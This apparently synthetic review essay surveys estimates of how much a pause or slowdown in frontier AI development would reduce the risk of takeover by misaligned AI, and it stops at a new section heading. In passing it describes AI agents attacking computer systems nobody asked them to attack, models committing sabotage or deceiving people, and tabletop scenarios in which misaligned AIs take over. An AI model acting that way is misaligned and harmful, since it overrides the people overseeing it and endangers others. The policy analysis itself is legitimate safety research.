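Two companion papers by the same author help separate the effect of pausing from the effect of doing more safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the laboratory takes compute for safety research from its customers and delays nothing. It devotes more than a third of its compute to safety research at the start and returns to the usual 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, and the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent.

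If the laboratory can also slow capability research, with the same loss to customers, the risk falls by at most another 0.9 points. Slowing research helps more when customers can give up more. If they lose 69 percent of the value of their services, it lowers the risk by a further 9 to 16 points, depending on how much of the compute that development frees at the end can go to them.

Mild slowdowns do little in these models, partly because growing compute offsets them. Halving the share of compute in capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by only 4.1 months. Slowing down lowers the hazard only if safety research works reasonably well. With about 15 percent of compute in safety research, a slowdown does harm if the productivity of that research is below roughly 16 percent of the fitted rate.

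Two of the simulations slow development by the same amount. Each cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety research stays at 5 percent of compute and the risk falls to 47 percent. In Gan's main paper, safety research gets 25 percent and the risk falls to about 16 percent. The year of delay alone therefore removes 28 percentage points of risk, and the added safety research removes about 31 more.

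*Prizes, Shared Hazard* also models how far three competing laboratories would slow down if one rule bound them all. The rule that best serves their combined interests nearly stops capability research, stretches the takeoff period to 69 months and leaves a 6 percent risk. If only one of the three slows down that much, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is 57 percent. One laboratory's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), countries also reduce risk more by pausing together. A 24-month pause that both sides respect leaves a risk of 6.7 percent, while the best pause by the leading country alone leaves 29 percent.

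### Other assumptions about safety research

Gan reruns the policies under ten versions of how safety research works. In each version, the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, each 12-month pause starts at its best date, and the laboratory catches up afterward. The table shows how many percentage points the pause takes off the risk in seven of the ten versions.

| Safety research | Freed compute to safety research | All compute to customers |
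|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 54.8 | 12.3 |
| A quarter as productive | 20.8 | 6.4 |
| Half as productive | 35.0 | 8.2 |
| One and a half times as productive | 65.5 | 16.7 |
| Half of the knowledge carries over | 41.9 | 9.5 |
| Speeds up as compute grows | 67.8 | 16.6 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 48.7 | 12.3 |

The pause lowers the risk in every version. The reduction varies about threefold within each column and more than tenfold across both columns, from 6.4 to 67.8 points.

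*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* varies productivity differently, keeping the danger of the models fixed and letting the full-speed risk change. A 12-month pause with usual safety research then lowers the risk from 86 to 60 percent when productivity is three quarters of the fitted rate, and from 32 to 6 percent when it is twice the fitted rate. The reduction is about 26 percentage points in both cases. More productive research makes each month of the pause more valuable, but it also makes development safer without a pause, leaving less risk to remove.

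None of these tests averages over the possible effects of safety research, as someone unsure about them would have to. Suppose research is equally likely to work at the fitted rate or to achieve nothing, and the full-speed risk is 75 percent in both cases. By the equation for pauses, a 12-month pause with the freed compute spent on safety research lowers the average risk to about 45 percent, compared with 15 percent if research were certain to work at the fitted rate. A second year lowers the average only to about 40 percent, because nearly all the remaining risk lies in the case where research doesn't work. The model may also make long pauses look better than they are, because it sets no limit on what research can achieve and assumes that each month removes the same fraction of the hazard, however many months came before.

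### What the model leaves out

Gan presents the magnitudes as judgments, not estimates, and lists several limitations besides the assumption that the laboratory obeys. In the model, compute grows at the same rate under every policy, though a company under a long pause might buy fewer chips, or more to get around a limit on its research share. The government in the model can also measure the hazard and tell safety research from capability research, which the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find very difficult.

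The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, on the theory that an AI still under control at that point can help to align its successors. This assumption has little effect on the estimated benefit of a pause. If the state hazard instead continues after takeoff and fades only as knowledge grows, a 12-month pause with the freed compute used for safety research removes 55.5 points, almost the same as in the main scenario.

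## Risk estimates attached to slowdown plans

Gan's simulations took their two main risk figures from the AI Futures Project. Published plans for slowing AI down include other judgments of this kind. Their authors describe a policy, say roughly how much time it would gain, and estimate how likely misaligned AI would still be to take over. Because they judge the result directly, they can account for factors that Gan's equations omit, such as the competence of regulators. But this also makes it hard to tell how much of a reduction comes from the extra time.

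### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, sorts scenarios by how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on alignment, then quickly hands further work to AI systems it has made as trustworthy as it can.

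Plan D assumes very little support. A small team inside the company gets limited compute, tries to get useful safety research from the AIs, and prepares for a handover that might be safe. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. The difference is 68 percentage points, or 6.8 points for each of Plan A's ten years. Cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.07, equivalent to removing about 26 percent of the remaining hazard each year.

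Greenblatt's estimates do not show what a ten-year pause would do by itself. If a government imposed a ten-year delay under Plan E, almost nobody would use the extra time for safety research. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This advice makes sense only if people can lower the risk noticeably by making good use of a few months or a little compute.

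### The plans in AI 2040

Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) with five others, so its estimates are not independent of his earlier ones. *AI 2040* describes its own Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

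Daniel Kokotajlo, the organization's executive director, discusses the plan in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Training stops completely for only part of the delay. It first stops for about six months in 2029 while governments set up ways to check compliance, then resumes at a cautious pace. It stops again in the 2030s, when AI matches top human experts, until researchers solve the remaining alignment problems, largely with the help of those AIs.

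In a supplement, Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimated the results of this plan and its alternatives. Hamamoto (2026) reports the figures in *What Is AI 2040?*, an article for a Japanese consultancy. Lifland gives the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, which the table converts to the risk of a takeover.

| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Takeover risk | Authors' odds that it happens |
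|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down and make AI research public | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the larger lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | US regulation slows the companies by at least two months | 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company slows down by at least a month, without regulation | 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
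| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Takeoff here runs from the automation of coding to AI that could take over the world. Gan's model uses a different end point. The risks are Lifland's medians over the ways each plan might go if someone attempted it from early 2029. Five of the authors gave the odds in the last column, and all five consider Plan D the most likely.

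The authors are also concerned about dangers other than takeover. They think Plan B carries a high risk of war, which its 50 percent takeover estimate does not include. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A at 72 percent, but the chance of a great future at only 42 percent. Under Plan D, the figures are 25 and 10 percent. The authors worry, for example, that a president or chief executive could use obedient AIs to become a dictator.

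*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, a halt to frontier progress for at least a few years. It is the plan closest to an ordinary pause, but Lifland's comparison gives no takeover risk for it. According to Hamamoto, the authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse within a decade or so. Alignment researchers would also learn less while capabilities stood still, so a new race would begin with less safety knowledge. However, Plan S has simpler rules, which regulators without expertise would be less likely to get wrong.

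Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and stable. The authors' preference therefore depends largely on their forecast of how long governments would cooperate. Someone who shares their view of alignment could still reasonably prefer a full halt.

### The American version

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed ways for the United States to start a slowdown alone. Besides a temporary halt, it suggested minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Another option would allow only AIs that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. The project prefers a cap on risk, if the government can run it competently.

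Under the cap, outside assessors would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate how much risk its plans would create over a given period. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit. In the worked example Gan used, the cap lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The AI Futures Project translates this into an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month for three companies.

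The monthly figure depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is about 42 percent, close to the 40 percent in the example. But 18 months is the length of the takeoff at full speed. If the cap stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same monthly risk would add up to about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent over those 30 months, each company would have to stay below 0.6 percent a month.

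The cap could also lower risk without much delay. A company could use safer algorithms that need ten times as much compute, monitor its AIs more closely, or withdraw a model it catches committing sabotage. The AI Futures Project prefers the cap to fixed compute shares partly because the cap rewards such measures, and partly because fixed shares add most of their delay early in the takeoff, when extra time is less valuable. The 35-point reduction is therefore an estimate for a whole system of regulation.

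The estimate also assumes that the system works. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors to call their AIs safe, and that the cap might do too little to encourage long-term alignment research. Lifland's 55 percent for Plan C+, which also relies on American regulation, is a median that includes poor implementations. This difference may explain much of the 15-point gap between the two figures.

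In Gan's simulations, a risk of about 16 percent remains under fixed compute shares much like the proposed ones. That is more optimistic than the judgment behind the simulations. The AI Futures Project expects a 40 percent risk to remain even under a well-run cap, which it considers better than such shares.

Hamamoto reports that in September Kokotajlo recommended to a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies cut the share of compute they use for AI research from around half to about 10 percent. By Gan's formulas, a cut from 50 to 10 percent would lengthen an 18-month takeoff by about ten months. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down by a similar amount, about a year, without losing its lead.

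### Points per year of delay

Dividing each reduction by the time gained gives a rough estimate of how much risk falls per unit of time. In the AI 2040 rows, the time gained is the extra takeoff time compared with Plan D. For the American risk cap, it is the most time that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain alone.

| Comparison | Extra time | Fall in takeover risk | Points per extra year |
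|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040, Plan D to C | 0.1 years | 15 points | 150 |
| AI 2040, Plan D to C+ | 0.5 years | 20 points | 40 |
| American risk cap | about 1 year at most | 35 points | 35 or more |
| AI 2040, Plan D to B | 1–2 years | 25 points | 12.5–25 |
| AI 2040, Plan D to A | 5 years | 47 points | 9.4 |
| Greenblatt, Plan E to A | about 10 years | 68 points | 6.8 |

Plan A's rate would be only 4.7 points a year if the time gained were the full ten years that the scenario delays superintelligence. Some of that delay comes before or after the takeoff as Lifland measures it.

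A rate of 150 percentage points a year cannot be the effect of time, since no probability can fall by more than 100 points. Going from Plan D to Plan A adds five years and lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.33, which is equivalent to removing 25 percent of it each year. At that rate, the five weeks that separate Plan C from Plan D would lower the risk from 75 percent to about 74 percent, but Lifland's estimate for Plan C is 60 percent. The first weeks may well reduce the risk more than later ones, but they would have to remove a third of the hazard to account for the whole difference.

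Most of the difference must come from how people use the time. In Plan D, companies may spend as little as 1 percent of their resources on safety. In *AI 2040*'s story of Plan C, the leading companies say they can spend 20 percent of their compute on safety and still move faster than China. A company could make that change without pausing.

Plan A differs even more. Hamamoto reports that Lifland expects it to provide a million researcher-years of safety work, 5,000 times the 200 in Plan D. Compute for safety research rises from 500,000 to 100 billion Nvidia H100 chip-years, a factor of 200,000, while the takeoff is only six times as long. Much of this work could not fit into a one-year takeoff, so there is no single way to divide the 47 points between time and effort.

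The plans also assume different political conditions. A government that can negotiate and enforce Plan A has probably seen enough danger to take it seriously, and the companies it regulates might be more careful even without a delay. If a court or a chip shortage delayed AI by five years but attitudes stayed as they are in Plan D, Lifland's 28 percent would not apply.

When 80,000 Hours asked how Plan A was most likely to fail, Kokotajlo answered that regulators might approve an AI they wrongly believed to be safe. He thinks this mistake is most likely early in the agreement, before regulators and scientists have had time to learn. A longer slowdown would help only if regulators used the time to improve.

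The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In around ten, the United States and China had already informally agreed to something like Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average. But roughly twice, the delay was wasted. Limits on compute left few people able to work with advanced AIs, the AIs could not help with alignment research, and little progress followed over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, development raced ahead, and misaligned AIs took over.

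These games are weak evidence about probabilities, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. The games do show what the low risk estimate for Plan A assumes, which is that the years of delay come with open research and capable AI assistants. The plan's authors would expect the same delay to reduce risk much less without them.

### Disagreement among the authors

Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact estimates, according to Hamamoto, but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His coauthors agree more about the risk under Plan A, the recommended plan, than about the risk of racing. They put the takeover risk under Plan A at 19 to 30 percent. For Plan D, under somewhat looser assumptions, their estimates range from 45 percent (Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Kokotajlo).

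They therefore also disagree about how much Plan A would achieve. If each author's estimate for Plan A lies within the group's range, Kokotajlo expects it to reduce the risk by 60 to 71 percentage points compared with Plan D, and Greenblatt expects 15 to 26. Their different starting risks don't fully explain this gap, since Kokotajlo's reduction is 85 to 91 percent of cumulative hazard and Greenblatt's is 40 to 65 percent.

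Their estimates for Plan C are just as far apart. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and Kokotajlo put the takeover risk at about 70 percent. Lifland and Romeo Dean put it at about 50 percent, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that solving alignment would probably take more than a year. He is not sure that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a very large number of fast, honest AI researchers might need only a few years. If he is right, a long slowdown would reduce the risk much more than a brief one.

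Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Taken literally, Greenblatt's estimates imply that Plan A is at most about a point safer than Plan C, though his 2025 post gave a risk of only 7 percent for a decade of international cooperation. Lifland's 50 percent for Plan C is lower than the 60 percent in his own comparison. The numbers probably refer to different versions of the plans, since one set accompanies a particular story and another covers many possible implementations. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview also attributes to Kokotajlo an estimate of a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. Differences of 5 or 10 points between these estimates therefore mean very little.

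How likely each plan is to happen also matters to anyone deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown. By Lifland's estimates, moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk of takeover by 4.7 points. The interview summary puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, slightly above the range in the supplement. The blog Bayesian Investor suggests, with low confidence, that increasingly alarming events may scare governments into a similar agreement.

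### Criticism of the plans and estimates

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post about further research, points out that nobody has publicly worked through other proposals in nearly as much depth as Plan A, which makes it difficult to judge how good they are. *AI 2040* itself gives the alternatives only short scenarios. More detail might have exposed problems in them or ways to improve them, so the comparison with Plan A could be unfair in either direction.

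A more serious uncertainty is whether the agreement would last. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Hamamoto reports that Alexander worries most about going so slowly that the deal falls apart. The START nuclear treaties lasted decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. Kokotajlo considers a breakdown the second most likely way for Plan A to fail. He argues that the world would at least be no worse off than without the deal, since people would understand AI better by then.

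That reply depends on what happens to the chips built in the meantime. Tom Davidson, another critic, would restrict the growth of computing power instead of the development of algorithms, so that a broken agreement would not lead to an even faster race. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A's approach, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and spare computing power would let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

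James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that an economy could grow by 50 percent in one year, as the American economy does in the scenario's 2032 chapter. The authors say they are uncertain about their economic figures. Slower growth would affect the takeover estimate only indirectly, for instance by leaving less money and computing power for safety research or by making the deal less attractive to voters.

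A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the plans neglect an obvious political option, a US government takeover of the AI companies. Plan B does merge the major American laboratories into one project under the president, but it also involves sabotaging China. None of Lifland's estimates covers a nationalized industry that slows down without attacking its rivals. Nationalization would end competition between American companies, but the government would still face the Chinese competition that limits Plans C and C+ to a few months.

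## What individual researchers say a year or two would buy

The slowdown plans combine extra time with larger safety budgets and new institutions, so their risk estimates don't isolate the effect of the extra time. Some researchers have addressed the value of an extra year or two more directly, mostly in forum comments and essays with a few paragraphs of reasoning and no model. Several gave no number.

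### Barnett and Greenblatt

In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Matthew Barnett put the chance that AI will directly cause human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4 percent. He was very skeptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. He thought safety researchers learn from seeing how AI behaves as it is developed and used, and that a pause would interrupt that feedback. He also thought the theoretical research popular on LessWrong had done almost nothing to make existing systems safe. He did not estimate the reduction from a pause, but given his 4 percent baseline, even a perfect pause could lower the risk by only about 4 percentage points.

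Ryan Greenblatt replied by describing a different pause, which would last two years and begin when AIs could automate all the work relevant to safety. Only general capability would stop advancing. Companies could keep finding uses for their models, and perhaps train cheaper or faster ones of the same ability. Greenblatt thought this would cut the risk of a misaligned AI takeover, in which AI seizes a large share of power against its developers' intentions, by around a half or maybe a third. He put that risk at about 30 percent if transformative AI is built, so the reduction would be 10 to 15 percentage points.

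Greenblatt thought AI might go from the level of human experts to far beyond it in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. Developers would then have perhaps a few months with AIs good enough to do the crucial alignment research before they had to hand all of it over to those AIs. He guessed that about 7 percent of developers' effort would go to alignment during those months. With the pause, they would have two years, roughly ten times as long, and could spend about 70 percent of their effort on it.

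Greenblatt's estimate requires only modest returns to research. A hundredfold increase in work is about 6.6 doublings. If every doubling removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, each needs to remove only 10 percent to halve the risk, or 6 percent to cut it by a third. But half of the doublings come from the shift in effort, which a company could make without pausing. On the same assumption, the shift alone would lower a 30 percent risk to about 21 percent, and the two years would then lower it to 15 percent. The time might matter more than that if some experiments have to follow one another, however many researchers there are.

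Greenblatt also argued that Barnett's point about feedback supports a pause. If AI improves very fast, people will have little chance to see how it behaves before they depend on it, and what they learned from weaker systems may no longer apply. On this view, a pause would restore the feedback that is lost at the default pace. Deployment would continue during the pause, which answers part of Barnett's objection.

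Greenblatt and Barnett seem to differ most over how fast AI will advance. Greenblatt understood Barnett to think that a very fast takeoff was unlikely, and suggested making the pause conditional. Governments would slow development only enough to keep at least two and a half years between the full automation of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Nobody would have to slow down if researchers had already found a robust way to align AI, or if the gap looked likely to be longer anyway, as it might if Barnett is right about the pace.

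Greenblatt's and Barnett's estimates of extinction risk are close. Greenblatt multiplied an 85 percent chance of transformative AI by a 30 percent chance of takeover and a 25 percent chance that a takeover kills everyone, which gives about a 6 percent chance of extinction. If his pause reduced extinction in the same proportion as takeover, it would remove 2 to 3 points of that risk. The same proportional cut would take 1.3 to 2 points off Barnett's 4 percent. Much of the gap between "hardly any effect" and 15 points therefore comes from counting different outcomes.

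Greenblatt calculated how much a pause would have to reduce the risk of AI takeover to be worthwhile, counting only people alive today. He treated a takeover as about as bad as the death of 60 percent of humanity, and a year's delay as bad as the death of 0.5 percent. A one-year pause would therefore have to remove about one fortieth of the takeover risk, or 0.75 percentage points of a 30 percent risk. A two-year pause would have to remove about one twentieth, and he expected it to remove seven to ten times that much, so it would be worthwhile even if he had greatly overestimated its effect.

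Barnett and Greenblatt also disagreed about the political side effects. Barnett feared that enforcing a pause would require authoritarian institutions and leave the world less free. Greenblatt expected a slowdown to spread power more widely, because a fast takeoff would leave a tiny group in charge of the strongest AIs before anyone else could react. Neither quantified these effects, and estimates of takeover risk don't include them.

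Another participant in the discussion supported delay but didn't expect it to make AI safer. This commenter thought alignment was impossible and put the chance of losing control of the future within 20 years at about 40 percent. In their view, a pause would be valuable because it would add good years, as treatment can for a patient with incurable cancer. Such a pause would not count as reducing risk under the definition used for the other estimates.

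### One year around the arrival of AGI

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a larger estimate for a shorter pause in the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). He thought a one-year pause right around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across the board) would improve the chance of AGI going well by at least 10 percentage points. He also guessed that it would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause, but said this was an initial guess and not very stable.

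Together, the two figures imply that ten years would gain at least 20 points. If one year gains 10 points and ten years gain 20, the other nine years gain just over a point each on average. Returns could diminish that quickly if researchers learn the most important things soon after they first have the real system to study, much as Bostrom assumes in his model. A constant rate of progress would also fit the figures, but only if each year removed about half of the remaining risk. By 2026, Kokotajlo thought that solving alignment would probably take more than a year, which suggests that he had come to give the later years more weight.

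Barnett replied that his probability of doom was not much higher than 10 percent, so he could hardly expect any intervention to lower it by double digits. His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that Kokotajlo was wrong about research. If a year of research removed a third of the risk, it would lower any estimate above 30 percent by more than 10 percentage points, but Barnett's by only about 3.

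A third commenter pointed out that the relevant baseline is the risk if AGI is built. Someone who puts the chance of AGI at 50 percent and the overall chance of disaster from it at 10 percent must think disaster is 20 percent likely once AGI is built. A pause when AGI arrives can therefore reduce risk by up to 20 percentage points.

Barnett and Kokotajlo agreed that, for people who mostly care about the present population, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. That figure matches the yearly death rate before the pandemic. Kokotajlo thought a pause at the right moment would plausibly meet this threshold even if he were much more optimistic about alignment. Barnett also found this plausible, but he doubted the explanations he had heard of how a pause would help and wasn't convinced that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

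### Carlsmith's threshold

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, defends slowing down at length in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He asks how much each year would have to achieve and then judges whether it could, but he doesn't estimate what one year would achieve.

Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at 0.75 percent, and considers Bostrom's 2.5 percent significantly too high. He also assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. If the starting risk is moderately high, he thinks this reduction per year would be "quite easy to achieve" for delays of years, though perhaps not of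 decades.

That judgment sets only a minimum, so someone who expects 2 percentage points a year and someone who expects 20 could both agree with it. Carlsmith comes a little closer to a forecast in a footnote, where he raises the possibility that the risk would fall by at least a point a year at first and then by more than 0.1 points a year for some time. Elsewhere he uses a 50 percent chance of extinction if one of two rival countries rushes ahead and a 10 percent chance if neither does, but he made up those figures to explain the incentives in a race.

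Carlsmith expects the first few years of restraint to be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. He also considers restraint most feasible in those years, since governments could restrict computing power for that long even if algorithms kept improving. He objects to picturing a single pause after which the old race resumes, and would prefer standards that apply at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step, much like a responsible scaling policy. The benefit of a year of restraint would then depend on how well those standards worked afterward.

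Carlsmith would use the time mainly to have AIs do alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. A pause would have to leave those AIs enough computing power. Some advocates of a halt would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment later, but Carlsmith expects biological methods of doing this to take more than a decade. Copying a human brain into software might eventually produce faster researchers, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people were working directly on that. A pause of a year or two would be nearly useless for either project but might be very useful for automated alignment research.

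He mainly worries that other dangers could grow during a pause. AI might reduce the difficulty of building biological weapons faster than defenses improve, and each year of waiting would then have to achieve more to be worthwhile. He also criticizes advocates who consider a pause worthwhile at almost any level of AI risk. If the risk were 1 percent, a year's pause that removed a twentieth of it would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points, which is below the lower of his two thresholds.

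### The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay

Carlsmith signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies. They warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not say how long a slowdown should last or estimate the risk.

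The copy of the letter's signatory list that akrolsmir made on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 533 signatories from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Such wide agreement is evidence that insiders take the danger seriously, but it can't show how much they think a year would help, because people with very different views on that could all sign.

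Mowshowitz collected some of their reasons in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Drake Thomas of Anthropic estimated a 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse, and called his numbers very approximate. He listed many uses for extra time, including better ways to understand what happens inside AI models, independent audits, stronger controls and the automation of alignment research. He did not say how much these would lower the 40 percent. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, was thinking of a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. That might leave less time for safety work than if AI progress continued at its present pace.

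Another signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, if used to advance alignment, "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He did not put a number on the starting risk or the reduction. "Seriously wrong" may cover more than extinction or a permanent loss of control. His example of catastrophic damage is a swarm of AI agents that takes over the entire internet and causes perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which he feared could become possible within 6 to 12 months.

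Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he considered models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He shares Barnett's premise that safety researchers need real systems to learn from, but believes those systems now exist. If he is right, an extra year for safety research would have been worth much less in 2023 than in 2026.

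Amodei had changed his mind about the pace because AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress much faster since roughly the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

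Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's position gives him knowledge that most outsiders lack and a financial interest in which kind of slowdown governments choose. Amodei gave no number or model, so readers have little to check his judgment against.

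A LessWrong commenter on an earlier essay of Amodei's put the overall chance of an AI takeover at around 40 percent, and at perhaps 20 percent if Anthropic were the leading company and had three months to spare for safety. The commenter thought a lead of two or three years, well spent, would make the risk "substantially lower". The drop from 40 to 20 percent depends partly on which company is ahead, so it can't be attributed to the three months alone.

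### How much delay a waiting period gains

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger from AI depends on people's choices, and that the right ones can make it very small. He still considered stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a speed limit instead. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic would begin with an experimental 14-day wait.

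Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations passed before AI escaped human control, and nothing progressed during each wait, he calculated that the commitment would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thought even this was generous, since there might be fewer than six generations left. He wanted Anthropic to stop whatever its competitors did.

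In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (December 1, 2026), Eli Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate the delay at two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the later point when AI can do nearly all white-collar work. His figures are medians of wide distributions.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
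| 14-day wait for each new model throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each model improvement, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

In Lifland's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. A pause can gain much less time than it lasts because researchers can improve algorithms and prepare the next run while they wait.

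None of these measures would gain the year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. The 60 to 90 days would gain less than half a year, and the 14 days about a month. Greenblatt's estimate gives a rough idea of the benefit. If two years halve a 30 percent risk at a steady rate, four weeks lower it by about 0.8 percentage points and five months by about 4. These figures may be too high, because Greenblatt assumed that most of the effort would move to alignment. Amodei's proposal would allow a company to use its newest model for safety research during the wait but would not require it.

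Lifland called the waiting period a good first step but recommended a longer one. His larger disagreement was about how much time safety requires. He wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AIs accelerating the research, and that people were more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Because the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he thought necessary, he considered an international agreement probably necessary too. He wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States was serious.

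Lifland's reply gave no percentages, and it doesn't contradict Amodei's September claim, because a year or two might greatly reduce the risk and still leave it far from very small. Greenblatt's two-year pause, for example, would leave a takeover risk of 15 to 20 percent. Lifland's estimate for the slowdown in *AI 2040*, with about five extra years of takeoff, was 28 percent. The reply does conflict with Amodei's November essay, where he seems to expect that good choices and a domestic slowdown would make the risk very small.

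### The statements compared

| Source | Baseline risk | Delay and timing | Effect on risk | Use of the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | none given | 1 year, around the arrival of AGI | at least 10 points; half the benefit of 10 years | not specified |
| Barnett, 2025 | 4% extinction within 30 years | 1 year | doubts a meaningful reduction; no number | expects little productive safety research |
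| Greenblatt, 2025 | 30% takeover | 2 years, once AIs can automate safety work | a cut of a third to a half | alignment research with capable AIs, at about 70% of effort |
| Carlsmith, March 2026 | none given | at least a few years | more than the 0.1–1 point a year required; no estimate | mainly automated alignment research |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | none given | none given | none given | addressing new risks, security and oversight |
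| Thomas, 2026 | 40% for extinction or similar | none given | none given | understanding models, audits, controls, automated alignment research |
| Amodei, September 2026 | none given | 1–2 years, before critical capability | "greatly reduce"; no number | alignment research on current models, public debate |
| Lifland, December 2026 | none given | many years | needed for a "very small" risk; no number | learning to align superintelligence with high confidence |

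## Conditional forecasts and expert surveys

Individual researchers' estimates may reflect temperament as much as evidence. Forecasting exercises and surveys collect many people's answers to the same question, and some ask for a probability under two different conditions. Comparing forecasts of catastrophe with and without a pause would seem to estimate the pause's effect directly, but hardly anyone has published both. The closest published forecasts compare scenarios with and without some other restriction, or with fast and slow AI progress.

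### The AI Pathways workshop

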